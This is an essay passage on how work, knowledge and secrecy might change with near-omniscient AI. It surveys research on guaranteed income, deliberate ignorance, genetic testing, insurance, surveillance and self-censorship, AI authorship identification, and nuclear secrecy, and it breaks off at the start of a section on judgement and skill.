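Many proposals for a world without jobs begin with a guaranteed income. In one of the largest American trials, partly funded by Sam Altman, Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. On average, the people who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and spent the largest share of the freed time on leisure. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but these gains disappeared by the second.

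Both sides in arguments about AI sometimes cite the trial, but it supports neither very well. The money did not make recipients idle or demoralised, nor did it make them lastingly happier, which suggests that income alone may not solve the problem. Most recipients also still worked, lived among people who worked, and knew that the payments would end.

An experiment among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh came closer to separating the effects of work from those of money. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 people to a simple paid job, weekly payments of equal value without work, or a comparison group. The job improved psychological wellbeing considerably more than the money alone did. When the researchers offered further work without pay, 66% of the workers were willing to do it for a time. The refugees had little else to do, since they could not legally work outside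 the camp, so a job may have been worth more to them than to someone with other activities, such as a club or a garden. The experiment also doesn't show which of Jahoda's five things helped them.

### Three psychological needs

Self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s, is one way to describe what the jobs supplied. According to the theory, everyone has three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is the feeling that one's actions are one's own. Competence is the feeling of being effective and mastering challenges. Relatedness is the feeling of caring for other people and mattering to them.

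The theory does not require people to outperform others to feel competent, even though competence looks like the need that superhuman machines threaten most. A beginner who learns to swim feels competent in a pool full of better swimmers. Ryan, Scott Rigby and Andrew Przybylski (2006) found that people enjoyed video games more when the games made them feel competent and free, though nothing practical depended on the score, which supports Suits and Danaher. The greater risk is that people will stop practising things that machines do for them, and so have fewer chances to feel competent.

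Machines threaten autonomy if people hand over their decisions to them, or if the machines' owners make decisions for everyone else. Losing a job could increase autonomy for someone with a secure income, but might reduce it for someone whose income depended on an official's approval. Machines may also threaten relatedness by making people need one another less. A chatbot can make a person feel cared for, but it gives them few chances to matter to anyone.

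Martela and Ryan (2016) tested whether people get more out of a game when playing it helps others. They had 76 people play the same simple computer game, and told half of them that good play would send rice to hungry people through the United Nations. Those players never met anyone they helped, yet they reported better mood and more meaning than the others. The study was small and measured the effect only once, straight after play, but it suggests that games satisfy people more fully when they also do some good. If a machine could send the rice without anyone playing, players who knew this would lose that extra satisfaction.

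Some communities already give people a purpose outside paid work. Only about half of ultra-Orthodox Jewish men in Israel have jobs, and many of the others study religious texts full-time. Their households are poor by Israeli standards, but in national surveys ultra-Orthodox Jews report higher life satisfaction than other Israeli Jews. Full-time study fills the day, is done with others, and carries high status, so it provides most of the benefits Jahoda found in employment. It also fits Bostrom's idea of traditions that machines cannot carry on for people. But the students believe their study matters to God and to their people, and many depend on wives who work.

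## Can a person be better off not knowing?

A machine that knew almost everything could tell a healthy woman which disease will kill her, or tell a groom whether his marriage will last. Under the standard theory of rational choice, both should be willing to hear the answer if it is free.

### The case for knowing

The British statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this claim in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why people should prefer to act on probabilities based on more evidence. Good imagined someone who has to choose one of several acts and can first make a free observation. He proved that

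Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxₐ EU(a | Eₖ) ≥ maxₐ EU(a)

Each Eₖ is a possible result of the observation, and P(Eₖ) is its probability. EU(a) is the expected utility of act a, the average value of its outcomes weighted by probability. The left side is the value of looking first and then choosing the best act, and the right side is the value of choosing now.

Suppose a man has a growth with a 40% chance of being dangerous. An operation would leave him with a life worth 70 points either way, because of its side effects. Leaving the growth alone gives him 100 points if it is harmless and 0 if it is dangerous, an average of 60, so without more information he should have the operation. A doctor then offers him a free and perfect test. If the growth is harmless, he keeps it and gets 100 points, and if it is dangerous, he has the operation and gets 70. Before he knows the result, this plan is worth an average of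 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88 points, so the test is worth 88 − 70 = 18 points to him.

The test can't make his plan worse, because he is free to ignore the result and have the operation anyway. The test is worth nothing only if the same choice would be best whatever the result. Several people found this argument before Good. Torsell traces versions of it to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who left his in an unpublished note, and to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published hers in 1931.

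### What the proof leaves out

Good's theorem assumes a decision-maker who is alone, perfectly consistent, and cares about information only as a guide to action. A blog post, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. Defenders reply that every supposed exception involves a hidden cost of learning, so the information was never free. They may be right, but if distress and lost hope count as costs, very few of the facts that people dread are free, and the theorem can't help anyone decide whether to ask about the others.

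The standard theory leaves out that a belief can hurt long before the event it concerns. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extends the theory to cover feelings that people have while they wait for an outcome, such as anxiety. If bad news would fill the man with the growth with dread, taking the test gives him a 40% chance of that dread. He should refuse the test if the dread would take away more than 45 points, because 40% of 45 is 18, the number of points he expects to gain from the test. This assumes that he can forget about the growth if he refuses. If he would lie awake wondering, the test also spares him that worry, so the dread would have to be worse to justify refusing.

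Caplin and Leahy also show that such feelings can make people inconsistent over time. A woman might sincerely plan to have a test next year, then put it off when the result would be only days away.

Some pleasures depend on ignorance. A football fan watching a recorded match wants to learn the score by watching, and Tao made a similar point when he compared machine proofs to spoilers. In Good's framework, the fan would lose nothing by hearing the score first.

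Information can also weaken motivation. Good assumed that people would use what they learned as their present selves would want, but people with weak self-control often don't. Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti (2000) showed that such a person may have good reason to refuse free information. For example, a former smoker may stay off cigarettes because she overestimates the danger of smoking one a week. Learning the true risk could tempt her to start again, and she might soon be smoking twenty a day.

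If a person can do nothing about a fact, the value of knowing it is exactly zero under the theorem, so even slight distress is a reason not to ask. But people may underestimate what they can do. Some inherited diseases can't be prevented, but a man who knows he will develop one can use that knowledge to decide when to retire and whether to have children.

### How many people want to know?

*Cassandra's Regret* (Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, 2017) reported the first nationally representative surveys of this question. Interviewers asked 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, in their homes, whether they would want to know the answers to ten questions.

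| Question | Germans who would not want to know |
|---|---:|
| What your partner will die of | 90.4% |
| When your partner will die | 89.5% |
| When you will die | 87.7% |
| What you will die of | 87.3% |
| Whether your new marriage will end in divorce | 86.5% |
| The result of a recorded football match | 76.9% |
| What you are getting for Christmas | 59.6% |
| Whether there is life after death | 56.9% |
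| Whether a sapphire you bought abroad is genuine | 48.6% |
| The sex of your unborn child | 40.3% |

The Spanish results were similar overall, though more Spaniards wanted a surprise at Christmas and fewer wanted one at a birth. Only 1.1% of the Germans and 0.6% of the Spaniards consistently wanted to know.

The researchers chose questions they thought people might not want answered, so the figures don't measure how often people would turn down a machine's answers in general. The sapphire question is also a poor test. Checking the stone would cost 50 euros and the buyer could not return it, so people may have refused just to save money. Refusals to learn about death and divorce are harder to explain, because those answers would be free and useful. Someone who knew when her partner would die could save the right amount for old age and be present at the death.

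Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain the refusals by regret. They propose that people compare the most they could regret if they asked with the most they could regret if they didn't, and avoid the larger. They give the example of a 50-year-old for whom news of a very early death would be worth −50, news of an average lifespan 0, and news of a long life +20. He could regret asking by as much as 50, but if he doesn't ask, the most he can miss is good news worth 20, so he doesn't ask. The rule ignores how likely each answer is, so he would refuse even if he were almost certain to live to 95.

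The theory predicts that people who avoid risk with money will also avoid knowledge. They were more likely to do so, but only by about 4 percentage points on average for gambles over gains and 3 for gambles over losses. Differences this small support the theory only weakly, since anxious people might avoid both gambles and bad news without thinking about regret.

Psychologists call such a refusal deliberate ignorance when the information matters to the person and is easy to get. Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel argue in *Homo Ignorans* (2016) that deliberate ignorance has important functions and is not an anomaly. Besides protecting feelings and preserving suspense, it can make people fairer, as when an orchestra auditions players behind a screen. It can also keep people from being overwhelmed by information, which would matter far more if machines could answer almost anything. But people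 also use ignorance selfishly, so whether it is wise depends on whom it harms. A banker who avoids learning how risky his loans are, for example, can deny responsibility when they fail.

### Genetic tests

When James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced, he asked the scientists not to tell him his result for APOE, a gene that affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Genetic tests are the closest thing we have to a machine that can predict a person's future, and researchers have spent decades following people who took them.

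Huntington's disease is the clearest case. It usually begins in middle age, destroys control of movement and thought, and causes death 15 to 20 years later. No treatment has been shown to prevent it. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene, and a simple test, available since 1993, can nearly always show with certainty whether they have it. In surveys before any test existed, most people at risk typically said they would take one. Sheharyar Baig and colleagues (2016) used the number of tests British clinics performed up to 2014 to estimate that only 17.4% of people at 50% risk had taken it, suggesting that many people want foreknowledge less when they can actually have it.

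Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey (2013) followed Americans at risk of Huntington's disease and found that untested people were too optimistic about their chances. They made decisions about matters such as retirement much as if they did not have the gene, while people who knew they had it behaved quite differently. Not knowing may have given untested people happier years, but those who did have the gene planned for a longer, healthier life than they would have.

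Few people who take the predictive test for Huntington's disease react catastrophically. Elisabeth Almqvist and colleagues (1999) collected reports from 100 centres in 21 countries. Of 4,527 people tested, 44 (just under 1%) had killed themselves, attempted suicide or entered a psychiatric hospital. Most of the 44 had received bad news. All five who died by suicide already had signs of the disease, so the illness itself may have contributed.

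Bad news may even be easier to live with than uncertainty. Sandi Wiggins and colleagues (1992) studied 135 people in Canada. Some learned that their risk was higher, some learned that it was lower, and others stayed uncertain because they declined the test or it was uninformative. After a year, both groups that had learned their risk were less depressed than the group that stayed uncertain.

These people had chosen to be tested, or at least to consider it, and they had counselling before and after. The large majority who never came forward might have taken the news much worse. Robert Green and colleagues (2009) addressed part of this problem with a randomised trial, the REVEAL study. They tested the APOE gene of 162 healthy adults who each had a parent with Alzheimer's disease, and randomly chose who would learn the result. Over the following year, those who learned it were on average no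 more anxious or depressed than those who did not. Among those who learned their result, carriers of the risky version felt more distress about the test than non-carriers.

REVEAL is good evidence that such news need not cause lasting misery. But its participants had also volunteered, the researchers excluded people who were already very anxious or depressed, and the gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's without making it certain. Nobody has run, or ethically could run, a trial that forces news of certain death on people who don't want it.

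People also tend to overestimate how long bad news will upset them. Elaine Sieff, Robyn Dawes and George Loewenstein (1999) found that people awaiting HIV tests expected to feel more distress some weeks after a positive result than people who had recently tested positive reported. Some of the Germans and Spaniards who refused to learn when they would die may have made the same mistake.

### What prediction does to a person

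Knowing a forecast can affect people even if it causes no distress. Tara Lineweaver and colleagues (2014) gave memory tests to 144 healthy older adults, some of whom knew their APOE result. Carriers of the risky version who knew they had it rated their memories as worse than carriers who didn't know, and did worse on one of the tests. Lineweaver's team did not assign people to the groups at random, but Bradley Turnwald and colleagues (2019) did when they gave people made-up results for a gene linked to endurance. Those told they had the unfavourable version then did worse on a treadmill, whichever version they really had.

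The results Turnwald gave people were false, but true ones could plausibly have the same effect. If a machine correctly tells a girl that she has little talent for running, she may run more slowly than she would have otherwise. The forecast would then seem more accurate than it should, because it would have helped cause the result it predicted.

Other forecasts can become wrong because the person hears them. A man who is told that he will order tea can order coffee out of spite. Unlike a forecast of an inherited disease, a forecast of his choices must account for his reaction if it is to remain reliable after he hears it. It might be easier for a machine to predict his choices in secret, which would not change his behaviour but would give a great deal of power to whoever held the predictions.

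Many people worry more that perfect prediction would mean their choices are not really theirs. Eddy Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter (2014) asked people to imagine a woman whose brain scanner predicts every decision she makes, including how she will vote. Most said she still had free will, but they were much less willing to say so if scientists could also use the device to change her decisions. This suggests that people object to control more than to predictability, though they might feel differently if they were wearing the scanner themselves.

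Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler (2008) tested whether people behave worse when they stop believing in free will. Thirty students read either a passage arguing that science has shown free will to be an illusion or one that did not mention free will. They then did mental arithmetic on a computer that would show the answer to each problem unless they pressed the space bar in time. Those who had read the argument against free will pressed it less often, and so cheated more. In a second experiment, students who had read statements in favour of determinism paid themselves more for supposedly correct answers.

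The result became famous, but later researchers mostly failed to reproduce it. Nicholas Buttrick and colleagues (2020) repeated the first experiment with about 600 people in several laboratories and found no effect on cheating. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2020) ran five studies with about 2,500 people in total and also largely failed to reproduce the result. Oliver Genschow and colleagues (2023) combined 145 experiments and found that such texts can slightly weaken belief in free will, but found no good evidence that they change behaviour.

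There is therefore little reason to expect people to become dishonest because a machine can predict them. The failed replications are weaker evidence about how someone would feel after years with a machine that was always right about her, because reading one page of philosophy barely changes what people believe.

### Bostrom's hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom classified the ways true information can do harm. Many of his categories concern weapons, rivals or markets, but several concern harm to the person who learns the information. Bad news poses a "disappointment hazard", and a football score poses a "spoiler hazard" to someone who has yet to watch the match. A "mindset hazard" is the risk that information will worsen someone's whole outlook. For example, a woman who learned the real motive behind every kindness she had received might become cynical, even if most of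 the motives were decent.

Some of Bostrom's categories depend on quirks of human psychology. People can benefit from a bias, such as a slightly inflated view of their own abilities, and accurate information can hurt them by removing it. Information can also distract or tempt people, as with the former smoker and her accurate figure. Another category covers things that are good partly because of what people believe about them. For example, a man may enjoy his reputation as a wit until he finds out that his friends laugh out of politeness.

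Bostrom's categories can help people notice a harm in advance, but he did not estimate how often each kind occurs. Most of the evidence concerns disappointment, and in the genetic studies the disappointment was usually milder than people had feared. There is much less research on changes of outlook. These could matter more if machines answered thousands of small questions about a person's life, because no single answer would seem important enough to refuse.

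### The right not to know

Some legal documents already protect people who prefer not to know. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine gives people a right to information about their health but requires doctors to respect a wish not to be told. A UNESCO declaration from the same year applies the same principle to genetic tests.

John Harris and Kirsty Keywood (2001) objected that a right to ignorance makes little sense as a form of freedom, because people can't govern their own lives without the facts that bear on their choices. The bioethicist Roberto Andorno (2004) replied that deciding what to know is itself a choice about how to live. He thought that people should normally have to state their wish not to know, and that it should give way when others could be seriously harmed. His view fits the evidence better, since people differ widely in what they want to hear and many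 who refuse a test seem to have thought about it. But Oster's findings suggest that people should hear what they may lose by not knowing before they choose ignorance.

A person's right not to know is hard to protect when a relative chooses to find out. Suppose a woman's paternal grandfather had Huntington's disease and her father has refused the test. If she takes it and has the mutation, her father almost certainly has it too, and he may guess the result from her expression.

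An AI adviser would often face such conflicts, because it could work out things nobody had asked about. It might infer from family photographs and blood groups that a man is not his daughter's father. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero point out in *Uncertainty about paternity* that this question can lead to litigation, divorce and disinheritance. Always volunteering what it knew would take away the man's choice about whether to find out, but deciding for him what he could bear would mean managing his life without his knowledge.

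The adviser would have to ask him how much he wants to know. In *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, Caplin and Leahy (2004) studied how much someone should pass on when beliefs themselves affect wellbeing. They showed that the usual economic method of inferring what people want from their choices can't answer the question. The adviser would also need to think about timing and wording, because even unplanned ways of giving information affect people's decisions. *Information Greenhouse* (2024) makes this point about doctors, who affect patients' decisions this way every day.

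Some people at risk of Huntington's disease want healthy children but don't want to learn whether they have the gene themselves. A fertility clinic can test a couple's embryos and implant only unaffected ones, without telling the couple whether it found any with the gene. An AI adviser could similarly recommend good disability insurance to everyone with a family history of the disease, without saying who would need it. However, a couple may go through fertility treatment unnecessarily if the parent at risk never had the gene.

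It is hard to keep information secret by leaving it out, because people can often infer it from what remains. Dale Nyholt, Chang-En Yu and Peter Visscher (2009) pointed out that anyone could probably infer Watson's APOE result from the DNA on either side of the gap, so a much longer stretch had to be removed. Similarly, if an adviser promptly told people whenever a test came back clear, they could infer bad news from its silence. To prevent this, it would have to withhold good results too, so people who wanted to avoid bad news would also have to give up the relief of good news.

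Asking people whether they want to know something can itself reveal the answer. If an adviser asks "Would you like to know something about your health?" only when it has found something, the question is frightening. To avoid this, the adviser would have to ask everyone, and ask before it looked.

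## What happens to a society in which little stays hidden?

A woman who dreads an answer can decide not to ask, but she can't stop her insurer, her neighbours or her government from asking about her. Societies rely on ignorance too. People can insure one another because they don't know who will fall ill. They obey rules partly because they don't know how often others break them. Nuclear powers feel safer when rivals can't find their missiles.

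### Insurance

Free information can't make a lone decision-maker worse off, according to Good's theorem, but Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that it can make everyone in a group worse off.

Suppose two people have 100 each and know that one of them will lose 80, with each equally likely to be the loser. If they agree now to share the loss, each ends up with 60. If a machine names the loser first, the lucky one has no reason to share, and they end up with 100 and 20. The average is still 60, so the announcement destroys no wealth. But losing money hurts more when a person has less of it, which economists often represent by measuring utility as the square root of wealth. Sharing gives each person a utility of √60, or about 7.75. Hearing the announcement first gives each an even chance of √100 = 10 or √20 ≈ 4.47, an average of 7.24. A guaranteed 52.4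 would be just as good, so the announcement harms each of them as much as losing 7.6 of their 60 would.

Hirshleifer concluded that cautious people would pay someone who knew the outcome to keep quiet until they had finished trading. News that arrives after a binding agreement doesn't deprive anyone of insurance. Earlier news can also make up for the lost insurance if people can use it to limit the damage. In this example, a warning would do so if it let the loser cut the loss from 80 to about 70 or less.

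Genetic tests can undermine insurance whether or not insurers see the results. An insurer that sees them can charge people with risky genes more or refuse to cover them. If only the customers see them, those who expect to fall ill buy more cover, premiums rise, and healthy people drop out. Cathleen Zick and colleagues (2005) followed people in the REVEAL trial of Alzheimer's testing. Within a year, about 17% of those who learned that they carried the risky gene had changed their long-term care insurance, compared with about 4% of those who did not get their results. The trial was small, but the difference is consistent with insurers' worry that people who learn they are at high risk will buy more cover.

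A 2008 American law bars health insurers from using genetic test results, but it does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Insurers could evade such bans more easily if a machine could estimate the same health risks from someone's shopping or typing.

Compulsory pooling is a more complete remedy. If everyone has to join at a price unrelated to their risk, as in a tax-funded health service, neither insurers nor customers can exploit what they know. People can then also benefit from warnings. In the example, if the loser hears early and cuts the loss to 70, the two share what is left and get 65 each, instead of the 60 they would have had without the warning.

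Pooling risk makes careful people help pay for careless ones, and it may lose support as forecasts improve. Healthy taxpayers now have a selfish reason to pay for other people's treatment, since they may need it themselves one day, but a reliable forecast of good health would remove that reason. Because a pool shares only money, it can pay for a dying man's care but can't give him extra years from someone else's life.

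Hirshleifer found a different problem when only one person has the forecast. In his example, everyone will have 200 units of corn next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad. Someone who secretly learns that conditions will be good can sell his claims to bad-year corn, which he knows are worthless, and buy more claims to good-year corn, ending up with 333 units. His whole gain comes from the people he trades with. If everyone heard the news, prices would adjust and they would all still have 200. People therefore have a reason to spend heavily on learning things first, even when society gains nothing. Public forecasts are more useful when people can act on them, for example by planting a different crop, so wide access to a forecasting machine would probably do more good than selling its answers to a few.

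### Rules that people break in private

In *Some social functions of ignorance*, Moore and Tumin (1949) questioned the assumption that ignorance is only a gap for education to fill. They argued, for example, that people keep to traditional values more readily when they know little about the alternatives or about how often others depart from those values.

Ignorance of alternatives doesn't always have this effect. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden couldn't receive it. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller (2009) found that those who could watch were more satisfied with the East German regime, perhaps because the programmes entertained them.

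The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz developed the argument about rule-breaking in a 1968 essay on what he called the preventive effect of ignorance. He borrowed a joke from the novelist William Thackeray, who imagined a world in which everyone who does wrong is caught and whipped, first the schoolboys, then their teachers, then the headmaster. Popitz thought no system of norms could survive such exposure. People who learned how many others cheated on their taxes or their spouses would see less reason to follow the rules, and punishment would lose its force if most people had suffered it.

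Officials already leave many detected offences unpunished. *The Selectivity of Legal Sanctions*, an older study of shoplifting, found that even when the announced policy was to report and prosecute every case, only 70% of detected cases led to a report and 55% to a sanction. If a machine detected every offence, the authorities would have to either punish far more people or decide openly which offences to ignore.

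In *Lifting the veil of ignorance*, Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut (2015) tested part of Popitz's idea. Each of 466 people rolled a die in private and reported the number. A report of one to five earned that many Swiss francs, and a six earned nothing. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but the researchers could estimate how much people lied overall, because honest reports would average 2.5 francs. Before a second roll, some participants saw the reports from an earlier study, some saw those of their own group, and the rest saw none.

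According to the team's slides, *The Preventive Effect of Ignorance on the Compliance with Social Norms*, the average claim then rose by about a quarter of a franc in both informed groups and fell by about as much in the uninformed group. So learning that others lied can lead people to lie more, even when nobody fears punishment. The effect was modest, though, and about half of the gap between the informed and uninformed groups came from uninformed participants claiming less.

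The result also depends on what people believed beforehand. Popitz assumed that people underestimate how often others break the rules. Opp, another German sociologist, has asked when false beliefs about rule-breaking protect a norm and when true ones do. If people overestimate how often others break the rules, learning the truth should strengthen the norm. British tax officials used this idea in letters telling late payers that most people pay on time. In large randomised trials, Michael Hallsworth and colleagues (2017) found that such letters led more people to pay.

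Some norms also deserve to lose support, and ignorance of other people's conduct can protect a cruel rule as easily as a good one. Diekmann's team cites the American researcher Alfred Kinsey, whose surveys in the 1940s and 1950s showed that many people had sex outside marriage or with people of their own sex. The findings shocked readers but made it harder to treat such people as rare deviants. The economist Timur Kuran (1991) made a similar argument about the fall of communism in eastern Europe. Many citizens privately opposed their governments but didn't know how many others did until they saw crowds in the streets.

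### Self-censorship

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor, that revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney's *Chilling Effects* studied how readership of Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects changed afterward. Reading these articles was still legal, but Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary by the research group where Penney was a fellow, reports that visits to articles about terrorist groups and their techniques fell by nearly 30%, and visits to articles on topics people considered especially private fell by more.

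Motherboard's *Snowden's surveillance leaks made people less likely to read about surveillance* notes that the decline in reading seemed to last, but also that many other things can change what people read online. Interest in terrorism might have been fading anyway. But the drop was sudden and coincided with the leaks, so fear of surveillance probably caused at least some of it.

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, built a mathematical model of how people respond to surveillance. Each person has an amount of dissent they want to express, from 0 to 1, and a level of boldness, which is how much they value expressing it compared with avoiding punishment. The authority chooses what to tolerate, how closely to watch and how severely to punish. It is more likely to notice strong dissent than mild.

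Suppose the authority tolerates no criticism and punishes in proportion to the offence. A woman would like to express criticism at a level of 0.8, and her boldness is half the severity of the punishment. If the authority does no special monitoring, her best choice is 0.25, because mild criticism is unlikely to be noticed and brings only a light penalty. At a surveillance level of 0.4, where 1 means that the authority sees everything, her best choice falls to about 0.08. At 0.5 her best choice is to say nothing, so surveillance can silence her well before it is perfect.

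Perfect surveillance removes the room for mild dissent. People speak freely if their boldness at least matches the severity of the punishment, and everyone else stays silent. If an authority sees all dissent, tolerates none of it and threatens a punishment severe enough to silence everyone, it never has to punish anyone, and the country might look contented from the outside.

The model doesn't always lead to this outcome. In simulations, an authority starts with moderate policies and adjusts them by trial and error. If enough people accept punishment early on, repression becomes a burden on the authority, which may never turn to extreme measures. The model leaves out organised resistance because each person decides alone, so it may underestimate how much people could achieve together. However, surveillance also makes it harder for them to organise.

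AI matters to surveillance mainly because it saves labour. Shortly before East Germany collapsed, its secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people, and they still couldn't read or listen to everything. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes reports that a Chinese policing platform links identity cards to physical characteristics, continuously checks behaviour for signs of instability, and sometimes prompts officials to act on uncertain results. It also describes OpenAI's ban on accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug code for a social media monitoring tool.

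### Anonymous writers

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished column, and it named her as the most likely author. Her article *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* says the model also identified her from a school progress report and an essay she had written 15 years earlier to apply to college. She ran some of the tests through accounts that held no information about her. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its writer Tom Chivers got the same result with part of his 2019 book, although this is a weaker test because the book could have been in the model's training data.

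Larger studies support Piper's experience. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models single texts without web search or a list of possible authors. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of about 15,000 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, though neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. The model also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in a year.

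Little-known writers are much safer from being identified. Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of 91 stories by authors unfamiliar to it, and Piper's friends who had published little under their own names also went unidentified. Models recognise people whose writing they have probably seen in training. Fable 5.2's stated confidence usually indicates when it is guessing, and on public texts it was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence. An employer who trusted those answers would still accuse the wrong person about one time in eight.

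An AI agent that can search the web needs to know less about a person's writing style to identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed the names and links, and asked an agent to identify them. It correctly identified 67% of them at a cost of $1 to $4 each, and about 90% of the names it gave were right. These users had not been trying to hide, so they were probably easier to find than most. Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator could have used the same clues. Pseudonyms once protected most people because it cost too much to pay someone with those skills to spend hours identifying each of them.

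Writers can partly protect themselves by having an AI rewrite their text. The method in *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) reduced a standard score for identifying authors by 60–70% on blogs and reviews. Desai and colleagues consider rewriting only a partial defence, because what people write about also reveals who they are. Deleting old posts doesn't help against models that have already trained on them.

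Piper defends anonymity as the only protection for outcasts, including gay people like herself, who for most of American history could hardly have described their lives under their own names. Losing anonymity is likely to do less dramatic harm too. A young researcher reviewing a powerful professor's paper may soften the criticism if the professor can find out who the reviewer is, and the journal will then get worse advice.

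### If everyone can watch everyone

The science-fiction writer David Brin thinks attempts to preserve secrecy mostly help the powerful. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he argued that cameras and databases would spread regardless of the law, and that privacy laws would hinder ordinary people more than governments and rich companies. He wanted citizens to be able to watch the police, officials and executives who watched them. He compared this to a restaurant, where diners can easily eavesdrop on the next table but mostly don't, because others would notice.

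The security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) replied that mutual visibility does not make people equal. A driver may be able to read a police officer's badge while the officer checks her licence, but only the officer can arrest her.

Evidence from Brazil supports Brin's argument about corruption. The federal government chose municipalities by lottery, audited their spending and published the results. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2008) found that voters punished mayors the audits exposed as corrupt, especially where local radio could spread the news. In a 2018 study with Eric Avis, they found that an audit reduced later corruption by about 8%, mainly because officials feared legal penalties.

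Results for the police are less encouraging. David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock (2019) studied more than 2,000 police officers in Washington, D.C., some of whom were randomly assigned body cameras. The cameras had no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints. Officers without cameras may also have changed their behaviour, which would mask an effect. Footage is also unlikely to restrain officers if nobody acts on it.

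Mutual transparency works best against people who hold power and have something to lose, and it offers much less to an unpopular minority. A gay teenager in a hostile town gains little from being able to read his neighbours' messages when they can also read his. Brin hopes that people would become more tolerant once they saw one another's faults. Attitudes to sex did relax in the decades after Kinsey, but too slowly to help many of the people who lost their jobs in the 1950s because of their private lives.

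### Hidden weapons

A country with nuclear weapons deters attack by making sure it could strike back afterwards. If an enemy could find and destroy all its missiles at once, deterrence would fail. In a crisis, the country's leaders might even fire first for fear of losing their weapons. Governments therefore put missiles in submarines at sea and on trucks that keep moving.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017) argue that better sensors and faster computers are making nuclear weapons easier to find. An attacker would need almost perfect knowledge of where they are, because a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. But a government might act rashly if it merely believed that its rival's machines had found all its weapons.

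Secrecy can also help leaders back down. In 1962 the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba, and President Kennedy privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. He kept the promise out of the public settlement because allies and voters might have seen it as giving in. If a machine had exposed every private promise, he might not have felt able to make this one.

But openness can also prevent wars. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs showed that it had very few. Reconnaissance later made arms control possible, and in a 1972 treaty the two countries agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. If a machine could find an illegal weapons factory in such images, governments could enforce some bans that they now reject because rivals might cheat.

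The political scientist James Fearon (1995) gave a more general reason to welcome openness. War is costly, so two governments that knew who would win should usually prefer to settle on terms similar to the war's outcome without fighting. They may fail to agree because each has private information about its own strength and an incentive to exaggerate that strength. A trusted forecast could remove that cause of war, but not the fear that a rival will break its promises once it grows stronger.

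Inspectors can confirm that a country is keeping an arms control treaty by counting its submarines in port, without learning where each one patrols. Deterrence depends on keeping those patrol locations secret. A machine that only counted submarines would make the world safer, but the ability to recognise submarines would also help a navy hunt for them.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nuclear weapons are hard to make, and so far only governments have made them. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered an easy way to build an equally destructive weapon from common materials. Governments could not have stopped everyone who wanted to build one.

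Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless societies become much better at preventing individual crimes and at solving problems that need worldwide cooperation. A machine with near-omniscient knowledge could discover many technologies quickly and explain each one to anyone who asked. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide.

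Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball, and Bostrom does not claim to. Knowing how to make a weapon is also different from being able to make it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and it killed people with nerve gas in 1995, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Defenders would have the same machines, and secrecy can leave them unprepared. However, defences against a discovery made in a day may still take years to put in place.

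Bostrom's most drastic remedy is constant surveillance of everyone, with AI used to detect signs that someone is preparing an attack. He recognises that a tyrant could use the same system to make opposition impossible. The system would closely resemble the policy that silences everyone in Daymude's model. Brin's mutual transparency would somewhat limit the danger of tyranny, but seeing an attacker would not stop him unless someone could reach him in time.

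Controlling the ingredients of a weapon is much less intrusive when some of them are rare. The basic physics of nuclear bombs has been public for decades, but few countries have built them, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to obtain.

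## What does constant access to a better adviser do to judgement and skill?

People would mostly ask a near-omniscient machine about everyday matters rather than weapons or secrets. They might ask which job to take, whether a mole looks dangerous, or how to answer an angry email.

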